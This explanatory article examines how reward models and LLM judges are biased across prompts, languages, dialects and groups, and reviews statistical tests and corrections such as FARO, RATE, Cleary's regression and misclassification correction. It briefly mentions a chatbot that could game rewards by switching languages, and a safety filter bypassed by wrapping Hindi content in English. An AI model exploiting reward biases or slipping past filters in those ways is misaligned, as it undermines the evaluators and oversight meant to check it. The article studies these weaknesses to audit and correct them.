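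Developers can make the levels comparable across prompts by using other kinds of data. *WildReward* (2026) trains on feedback from real conversations, graded on one scale for all prompts, and reports that its scores are more comparable across prompts than those of conventional reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require the two responses being compared to answer the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would put the levels on a common scale. The usual accuracy test can't detect a problem with the levels, because it only checks whether a reward model ranks two responses to the same prompt as people did. *Poolwise* (2026) therefore examines whether that test predicts how well a reward model selects responses across prompts.

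### Which comparisons still work

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) compare rubric lines, so they can't be applied to a reward model that gives only an overall score. A few reward models score several attributes before combining the results, and an auditor who could see those separate scores might treat them as items.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt still works, because the constant cancels. So does a regression that gives every prompt x its own constant:

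reward = c_x + b × (quality) + γ × (group)

If the measure of quality is good, γ is the bias. But the regression can estimate γ only if both groups have responses to the same prompts. If one group's responses all answer physics questions and the other's all answer economics questions, any value of γ fits equally well, because the constants can be adjusted to offset it.

### Equal averages on different prompts

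That problem affects the benchmark that Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They point out that different groups of people ask different questions, so swapping "he" for "she" in a fixed prompt misses some ways a model could serve a group badly. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and treated the fields as occupational groups. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's real abstract. They define a reward model as fair if it gives every field the same average reward.

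None of the eight reward models passed. In each one, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

These differences are impact and don't show bias. The benchmark assumes the abstracts are all equally good because experts wrote them, but a reader might reasonably find one field's abstracts clearer or more complete than another's. Even if the quality were equal, the scores could still differ because each field has its own prompts and therefore its own constants. Most models favored similar fields, which could reflect real differences in the abstracts as easily as a shared bias.

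Another problem is that the benchmark's main measure divides the largest gap between two fields by the average reward. If two fields average 1.0 and 1.5, the result is 40%, but adding 10 to every reward reduces it to 4% without changing any preference. One model got −112% because its average reward was negative. Song and colleagues conclude from this measure that the best reward models are also the fairest. But Nemotron-4-340B, the top-ranked model, had the second-largest differences of the eight models on analysis of variance, a standard test that compares the gaps between fields with the spread within them.

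An auditor could keep the different prompts and add a second response to each, such as the same abstract with its main result removed. The drop in reward doesn't depend on the constant, so the auditor could compare it across fields, provided the edits worsen the responses equally in every field.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also compare reward levels across prompts in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*. They found that a Bradley-Terry reward model gave clearly different rewards to data about being helpful and data about avoiding harm, and they argue that this can steer a chatbot towards one kind of data. But a chatbot doesn't choose its prompts, and adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't favour any of them. Their remedy makes the reward gap between the better and worse response more equal across pairs, and any such constant cancels out of that gap.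 Equal gaps aren't necessarily fair, because some pairs of responses really are closer in quality than others.

### Fairness constraints on pairs

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add fairness to the training itself. Their method, FARO, penalises a reward model when the probability it gives to people's actual choices differs between groups. This probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the free constant doesn't affect it. FARO has three versions:

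- *Demographic parity* compares the average probability across groups.
- *Equalized odds* compares it separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- *Counterfactual fairness* compares it among people who share another attribute, such as age or education.

The first version measures impact. Suppose one group's pairs usually contain an obviously bad response, while another group's usually contain two good ones. A perfect reward model might give the chosen response an average probability of 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. FARO would penalise this 30-point gap, even though the model's probabilities are accurate for both groups.

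The other two versions match the pairs on something other than how close the choice was. Equalized odds matches them on the reward model's own ranking, which has the same weakness as matching letters on a judge's own total. Counterfactual fairness works as a test of bias only if age or education accounts for the differences in how close the choices were. If people's choices are biased, a reward model can satisfy all three versions by reproducing that bias equally well for every group.

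FARO may still be useful. Choi and colleagues applied it to three small language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. On questions without enough information to answer, the bias score fell for every model with every version of FARO. The largest fall was from 14.7 to 6.8, for Gemma 2 2B with demographic parity, and its accuracy on these questions hardly changed (63.9% before and 63.2% after). However, they compared the results with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data.

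### Higher scores for less common languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. They tested four reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and four judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B.

Languages with less text on the web got higher scores. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top for nearly every model, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom. The rank correlation between a language's average reward and its share of a large web archive was −0.81. The judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points.

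Accuracy on pairs didn't reveal any of this. On safety questions, one Skywork reward model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every response that scored above a single cut-off, 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One reply, which accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech and hate speech, failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

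Difficult content can't explain the differences between languages, because the content is the same in all of them. The researchers also tested whether scores rise when a text is hard to predict, using the probability that the underlying language model assigned to the whole response. Across languages, rewards did rise as responses became less probable, with a correlation of 0.81. But language still helped to predict the reward in a regression that controlled for this probability. Within a single language, the less predictable chat responses mostly got lower rewards, when they should have got higher ones if difficulty itself raised scores.

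A prompt's Hindi translation can have a higher free constant than the English original without affecting the training loss, so part of the shift in the reward models' scores may be arbitrary. The judges' results are better evidence of a real bias, because a rubric gives a 4 out of 5 the same meaning in every language.

A safety filter with one cut-off will pass harmful replies in Hindi more easily, whatever the cause. Subtracting a separate constant from the scores in each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. Much of the remaining gap came from differences in the spread of scores and from particular responses that gained more in one language than in another. The correction also depends on identifying the language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and applying the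 lower English cut-off raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a chatbot could learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages. Testing this would require a Hindi and an English answer to the same prompt, which their data don't include.

### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did make comparisons on the same prompt. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and translated them into African American Language (also called African American English) using a program with grammar and spelling rules. They tested 17 reward models.

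When everything was in the dialect, the models' accuracy at picking the better response fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was significant for 12 of the 17 models. For example, one model favored a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favored a reply that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The researchers next kept the prompt in the dialect and compared two versions of the same response, one in the dialect and one in mainstream English. All 17 models gave the mainstream English version a higher reward, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the difference is a real preference. Whether it is a bias depends on what a good reply is. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one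 that used standard English.

The program may also have exaggerated the effect. Speakers who checked the spelling rules on social media posts thought the results kept their meaning (4.69 out of 5) but sounded only moderately natural (3.01), and one translated response contained the word "uploat". On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their translations, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts are an imperfect check because they had no prompts and don't resemble a chatbot's replies, but the mixed result suggests that the models were partly penalizing odd spelling.

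### Rewriting twice

Language models can make more natural edits than a set of rules, but they often change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, have a method for cancelling these extra changes. To measure how much a reward model values an attribute, such as length or a positive tone, an auditor would:

1. Take a response that has the attribute and ask a language model to remove it, changing nothing else.
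2. Ask the same model to put the attribute back into the rewritten version.
3. Score both rewrites with the original prompt, and subtract the reward without the attribute from the reward with it.
4. Do the same in the opposite order for responses that lack the attribute, and average all the differences.

Only the two rewritten versions are scored, not the original response. If the language model tidies whatever it rewrites, it tidies both versions, so the effect of tidying cancels out when their scores are compared.

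In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its reward. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the typos while rewriting the reviews, although nobody had asked it to.

| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
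| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting a review with a vowel has no effect on its score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by 2 points. Over the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimates from the single rewrite and from a plain comparison of averages became less accurate as typos increased.

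On real reward models, the measured effects of length were much smaller with the double rewrite than with the plain comparison. Long responses in the test data evidently had other qualities that raised their scores, so part of the apparent length bias was impact.

RATE assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. Dialect could break the first assumption. If a model adds odd spellings whenever it writes African American Language and removes them whenever it writes mainstream English, the two rewrites still differ in spelling, and the effect of that difference doesn't cancel out. Similarly, shortening a response may delete a useful fact that lengthening doesn't restore. RATE also can't show whether an effect is a bias, since a reward model should respond to some attributes, such as helpfulness.

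### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A judge with a small bias makes a few wrong decisions. When the same bias is in a reward model, a chatbot can learn it. The standard training objective rewards high scores and penalises changes from the original chatbot, with a setting β for the strength of the penalty. If training worked perfectly, the odds of the chatbot writing response a instead of response b would become

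new odds = old odds × exp((r_a − r_b) / β)

If a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of replies in formal English, it predicts a 55% chance that a formal reply will be chosen over an equally good informal one. An audit could easily miss a bias that small. But if the original chatbot wrote formally half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a formal reply by e², or about 7.4, and the trained chatbot writes formally 88% of the time.

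Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect without any training. Suppose 10% of drafts are formal, all are equally good, and the reward model gives formal drafts a bonus, however small. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will then be formal 81% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of them is formal. Real drafts differ in quality, so the effect would usually be weaker.

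### What happens to images

Reward models for image generators show this amplification in practice. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. For each prompt, they regressed the score on race, gender and their combination. Each regression used a single prompt, so the free constant couldn't affect the result.

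Two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". When the prompt was an occupation, they tended to rank images of women higher for jobs held mostly by women in the United States, and images of men higher for jobs held mostly by men. Some images also differed in details such as earrings or background, but the racial rankings were consistent across three image collections.

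The researchers also used the reward models to improve images. An image generator starts from random noise, and they adjusted that noise step by step to raise the image's score. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", didn't mention race. Of the images that didn't show a white person at first, 89% showed one after optimisation with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. Images that showed a white person at first almost always still did afterwards.

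These percentages may be somewhat inaccurate because the researchers also used a version of CLIP to classify race, and optimising an image for a related model could mislead the classifier. Another reward model, PickScore, made images more sexual. The share that a filter flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a similar bias to people. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher even when both faces were real photographs, including when the instructions asked only about image quality. An auditor who matched images on human preferences would miss this bias, because the reward models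 learned it from people.

The researchers next edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five reward models trained on human preferences (0.49 to 0.68). The exception was ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put less weight on personal taste. The editing could have changed image quality as well. But HPSv3, the only model whose training included real photographs, also scored attractive faces higher in two collections of unedited photographs (a correlation of 0.35 in both).

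Optimisation could override the prompt. The image generator PixArt-α, when given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", produced images that averaged 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87.

Mannering and colleagues also tried a correction. They used 1,000 images to estimate how much a reward model adds to a score for attractiveness, then subtracted that amount from the scores of other images. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. Like the length correction for judges, it treats the whole association as bias, so if the more attractive faces were also better drawn, it would remove credit for real quality. Optimisation can exploit even a small bonus, so a correlation of 0.09 may still be enough to change the faces.

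## Does the same score predict the same outcome for every group?

A company might send customers every reply that an AI judge scores at least 8 out of 10. It wants an 8 to mean the same chance of solving the customer's problem, regardless of which model wrote the reply or who asked. If that chance differs between groups, the judge's scores have predictive bias.

### Cleary's test for a judge

Cleary's definition of test bias, given in her 1966 report *Test Bias*, concerns predictions that are consistently wrong for one group. The usual way to check is a regression:

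outcome = b0 + b1·X + b2·G + b3·X·G

X is the score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If b2 and b3 are both zero, one line predicts the outcome equally well for both groups. Cleary's regression uses the judge's score to predict a later outcome, whereas the logistic regression for DIF uses an independent measure of quality to predict the judge's verdict.

For a judge, the outcome could be an expert's verdict or whether the customer had to write again. The groups could be the models that wrote the replies or the people who received them. Suppose a panel of experts later scores two chatbots' replies out of 100. If b2 is −3 and b3 is zero, the panel scores the second chatbot's replies three points lower than replies from the first with the same judge score. If b1 is 0.8 and b3 is −0.2, ten more points from the judge predict eight more from the panel for the first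 chatbot and six more for the second.

Differences in slope are hard to detect. If the judge's scores correlate with the panel's at 0.7 for one chatbot and 0.6 for the other, and both sets of scores have the same spread, a test on 200 replies from each will find the difference only about one time in four.

### Why an unbiased judge fails the test

Suppose a judge scores letters out of 100, and each score X is the letter's true quality θ plus random error. If ρ is again the share of the variance within each group that reflects real quality (the *reliability* of the scores), the expected quality of a letter is

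E[θ | X, g] = ρ·X + (1 − ρ)·μ_g

where μ_g is the average quality in group g. SIBTEST uses the same formula to correct the matching score.

Suppose ρ is 0.7, the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, and average quality is 60 in the reference group and 50 in the focal group. A reference-group letter with a score of 60 has an expected quality of 60. A focal-group letter with the same score has an expected quality of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50, or 57. The gap is three points (0.3 standard deviations) at every score, so Cleary's regression gives a b2 of −3 even though the judge treats the two groups alike. A single line fitted to equal numbers of letters from each group would overestimate the focal group's quality by 1.2 points on average and underestimate the reference group's by the same amount.

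Now suppose the judge takes b points off every focal-group letter. The gap becomes

(1 − ρ)·10 − ρ·b = 3 − 0.7b

which is zero when b is about 4.3. In this example, a judge can pass Cleary's test only by marking every focal-group letter down by 4.3 points. This is a simple case of the conflict between measurement invariance and equal prediction, which Millsap (2007) revisited in *Invariance in Measurement and Prediction Revisited*.

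The test is still usable if the auditor first works out the gap that an unbiased judge would produce, which requires the right estimate of reliability. For the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's audit, the reliability of a single score fell from 0.88 to 0.72 when the judges' disagreements about particular essays counted as error. They should count here, because a judge that consistently scores a particular essay too high or too low is still making an error. In the example, an auditor who used 0.88 would expect only 1.2 points of the 3-point gap and might blame bias for the other 1.8.

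Measurement error also explains why reversing the regression can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an unbiased expert also scores the letters, with a reliability of 0.8. Among letters the expert scored 60, the judge's average is two points lower for the focal group. Among letters the judge scored 60, the expert's average is three points lower for the focal group. The judge seems to penalize the focal group in the first comparison and favor it in the second, but neither the judge nor the expert is biased.

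This affects how to interpret decades of research on employment and admissions tests. Borsboom and colleagues note that predictions based on the majority's regression line are commonly too high for lower-scoring minority groups. An unbiased test with ordinary measurement error would give the same result, although they note that some researchers take it as bias against the majority.

In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) used simulations to examine how well the regression detects true bias. They varied sample size, the minority's share of the sample and the reliability of both the test and the job performance measure, among other conditions, in more than three million combinations. They concluded that the results cast doubt on the established view that employment tests are either unbiased or have only intercept differences that favor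 minorities.

### Rival rules for the pass mark

Robert Thorndike and Nancy Cole proposed rules about who passes rather than about prediction errors. Thorndike's 1971 rule requires the number of people who pass in each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. Cole's rule, like equality of opportunity, gives people who would succeed the same chance of passing in every group.

In the example, a letter counts as good if its true quality is above 55. If quality follows a bell curve in each group, about 72% of the reference group's letters and 28% of the focal group's are good. The table shows pass marks that would satisfy each rule, assuming the judge's errors also follow a bell curve.

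| Rule | Reference pass mark | Focal pass mark | Good reference letters that pass | Good focal letters that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark for everybody | 55 | 55 | 87% | 77% |
| Cleary: same expected quality at the pass mark | 52.9 | 57.1 | 92% | 66% |
| Thorndike: as many passes as good letters | 54.0 | 56.0 | 89% | 72% |
| Cole: same chance for every good letter | 55 | 52.6 | 87% | 87% |

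Cleary's rule concerns predictions and doesn't set a pass mark. The marks in the table come from predicting quality with each group's own line and passing every letter whose predicted quality is above 55. Thorndike's and Cole's rules would also allow other pairs of marks.

With a pass mark of 55 for everyone, the judge is too generous to the focal group by Cleary's rule and too harsh by Cole's. Cleary's rule reflects the fact that a focal-group letter with a score of 55 is probably weaker than a reference-group letter with the same score. Cole's reflects the fact that good focal-group letters tend to be only just good enough, so an error that lowers the score is more likely to make them fail.

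Borsboom and colleagues proved a general version of this for an unbiased test and two groups that differ in average quality but not in spread. With a single pass mark, a larger share of the stronger group's good candidates pass, and a larger share of its passes are deserved. In the example, 91% of the reference group's passing letters are good, compared with 69% of the focal group's. In the weaker group, a larger share of the weak candidates fail, and a larger share of the fails are deserved. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) later corrected and generalised these results.

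Equalising the error rates would require different pass marks for different groups, which Borsboom and colleagues say many people regard as unfair and which may be illegal. That objection is much weaker when the groups are chatbots. A company wrongs nobody by demanding a higher score from a weaker chatbot's replies, but doing the same to pupils would hold equally good work to a different standard because of who wrote it.

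### A check for each model

A developer who wants to compare chatbots usually needs each one's average quality, not a prediction for every reply. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a method for this that includes a check close to Cleary's. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five chatbots:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the base model;
- the same model with a different random seed;
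- the same model with different standing instructions;
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- a chatbot that gave deliberately poor and confusing answers.

GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and the criterion was a score from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The study therefore measured how well a cheap model's scores predict an expensive model's scores, not how well they predict human judgments.

The method first fits a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected GPT-5 scores, using a sample of the base model's answers. It then applies the curve to the judge's scores for every chatbot's answers. To check the curve, GPT-5 also scores a small sample of answers from each of the other chatbots, and the analyst tests whether the actual scores minus the predicted ones average zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend using 50 to 200 of these GPT-5 scores per chatbot.

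Three of the four chatbots passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed, with actual scores 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, with automatic tests of the code as the criterion, GPT-4o-mini failed when it judged its own programs, and the predicted scores were 0.065 too high.

Calibration improved the estimated averages much more than the rankings. When the unhelpful chatbot was excluded, 95% confidence intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained the true average, while intervals from the best calibration method contained it about 95% of the time. Averaged over many sample sizes, the share of chatbot pairs ranked in the right order rose only from 90.9% to 94.4%. With all the prompts and GPT-5 labels for 5% of the answers, that share reached 99%, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything.

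A judge can fail the check without being biased towards a chatbot. In the example with the letters, a line fitted to the reference group predicts an average quality of 53 for the focal group, whose true average is 50, so the unbiased judge fails by three points. The judge's raw averages, 60 and 50, are correct, and the "calibrated" ones understate the difference between the groups. The same effect probably explains some of the unhelpful chatbot's 0.31, because its answers were much worse than those used to fit the curve.

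Passing the check doesn't prove that the same score predicts the same outcome for every group either. The check tests only averages, whereas Cleary's regression also tests slopes. If the curve is 0.1 too high for a chatbot's best answers and 0.1 too low for its worst, the errors can cancel out in the average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the check within ten bands of scores, which would reveal these errors but requires more labels.

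### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Two other methods estimate the share of good answers from a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and a small set of human labels. *Misclassification correction* uses the labels to estimate s, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f, the share of bad answers that it passes. If p is the judge's overall pass rate, then

share of good answers = (p − f) / (s − f)

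*Prediction-powered inference* instead takes the judge's pass rate on all answers and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones.

The choice matters when the labels come from one group and the answers from another. The unbiased judge from before passes 80% of strong letters and 30% of weak ones in both groups. The reference group has 60 strong letters out of 100, and the focal group has 40. Suppose people label only reference-group letters, and the auditor uses those labels to estimate the share of strong letters in the focal group.

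| Method | Estimated share of strong focal letters (true share 40%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% |
| Share of strong letters among the reference group's passes and fails | 55% |
| Misclassification correction | 40% |

Prediction-powered inference does not change the estimate, because the judge's errors on the reference group happen to cancel. The third method assumes that 80% of passing letters and 30% of failing letters are strong, which is true only of the reference group. Misclassification correction gives (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 40%.

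*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption behind each method. Misclassification correction requires the judge to treat equally good answers alike in both sets (measurement invariance). The third method requires a verdict to have the same meaning in both sets (equal prediction). These conditions rarely hold together, so a correction that carries over from one group to another under the first condition will usually fail under the second.

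Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this advantage of misclassification correction on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. When the first answer won 30% or 70% of the labelled pairs but 51% of the rest, their own method was off by about 0.14, while misclassification correction stayed within about 0.01 on average. But when the first answer won the same share of both sets, their method's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for misclassification correction.

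Misclassification correction fails when the judge is biased. Suppose it passes only 70% of the focal group's strong letters and 20% of its weak ones. The group's pass rate falls from 50% to 40%, and a correction based on the reference group's labels estimates the share of strong letters as (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 20%, when the true share is 40%. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the 10-point bias to a 20-point error. The worse the judge is at telling strong letters from weak ones, the smaller the denominator and the larger the error.

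Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with real models. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
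| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Misclassification correction, shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Misclassification correction, separate for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from −49 to −19. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a difference between s and f of 0.09, versus 0.38 for Qwen. Separate misclassification corrections avoided a confident wrong answer, but their interval ran from −64 to +53. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but exaggerated the size of the gap. Fiedler used a version that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels in that case.

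Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for every model and treating a clear difference between models as a reason not to share a correction. This check can miss a problem. In the mathematics results, the difference in s − f was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind when the two models were practically tied.

If every group has to be labelled separately, the judge may not be worth using. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if half the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right at least 85% of the time for misclassification correction to be worthwhile. Below that, averaging the human labels alone gives a more precise estimate, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

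### When the raters don't resemble the users

The human labels may come from the wrong people. Crowd workers tend to be younger than the general population, for example, and some skip upsetting material. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a correction for this. It estimates the average rating that the intended users would give as

average of m over the users + average of w·(r − m) over the raters

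Here r is a person's actual rating. A model computes the prediction m from the person's characteristics, the content, and the rating a judge gives when told to answer as someone with those characteristics. The weight w is larger for kinds of people and content that are underrepresented among the ratings.

Suppose 20% of the raters are over 40, compared with half of the users, and the predictions are accurate for younger people but two points too high for older ones. Without weights, the second term lowers the estimate by 0.4 points. With a weight of 2.5 for older raters (50% divided by 20%), it lowers the estimate by the full point needed. If the predictions were accurate for everybody, the weights wouldn't matter. The method is called *doubly robust* because either good predictions or good weights are enough for an accurate estimate.

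Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data in which they controlled how unrepresentative the raters were. On human safety ratings of chatbot conversations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 40% for the best version of prediction-powered inference. On a second dataset, where GPT-5 supplied the ratings in place of humans, the figures were 93% and 66%.

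The method assumes that raters and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike. If older paid raters are more comfortable with technology than older users, weighting by age won't correct for that difference.

### Which outcome can an auditor trust?

Answer keys, experts and other models have the same strengths and weaknesses whether they are used as criteria or as matching variables. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same company, and any bias they share would not show up in Landesberg and Narayan's check. Landesberg and Narayan state that they assume the criterion reflects what the people concerned value.

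User outcomes are often the measure closest to what a company cares about, but they depend on more than the reply. Customers with old pipes may write again about a leak even if the advice was good. The company also sees outcomes only for the replies it sent. It can use these to fit Cleary's regression above the pass mark, but not to check Cole's rule, which requires knowing how many good replies the judge failed. Experts could estimate that number by assessing a random sample of the failed replies.

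A biased criterion can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose the experts take five points off every focal-group letter in the example. With an unbiased judge, the gap in Cleary's regression grows from three points to eight, so the judge appears very generous to the focal group. If the judge has learned the same five-point penalty, the gap is 4.5 points and the judge still appears generous, although it marks down every focal-group letter. Correcting the unbiased judge with the experts' labels would add their bias to the judge's scores, lowering the focal group's average from 50 to 45.

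Thorndike's and Cole's rules don't avoid the problem, because they rely on the same criterion to decide which letters are good. More labels from the same experts don't help either. The auditor has to test the experts too, for example with the same kind of edited pairs that can be used to test a judge. If the experts score the second-language versions five points lower, and they react to real letters in the same way, the auditor can add five points to the experts' scores for the focal group before using them.
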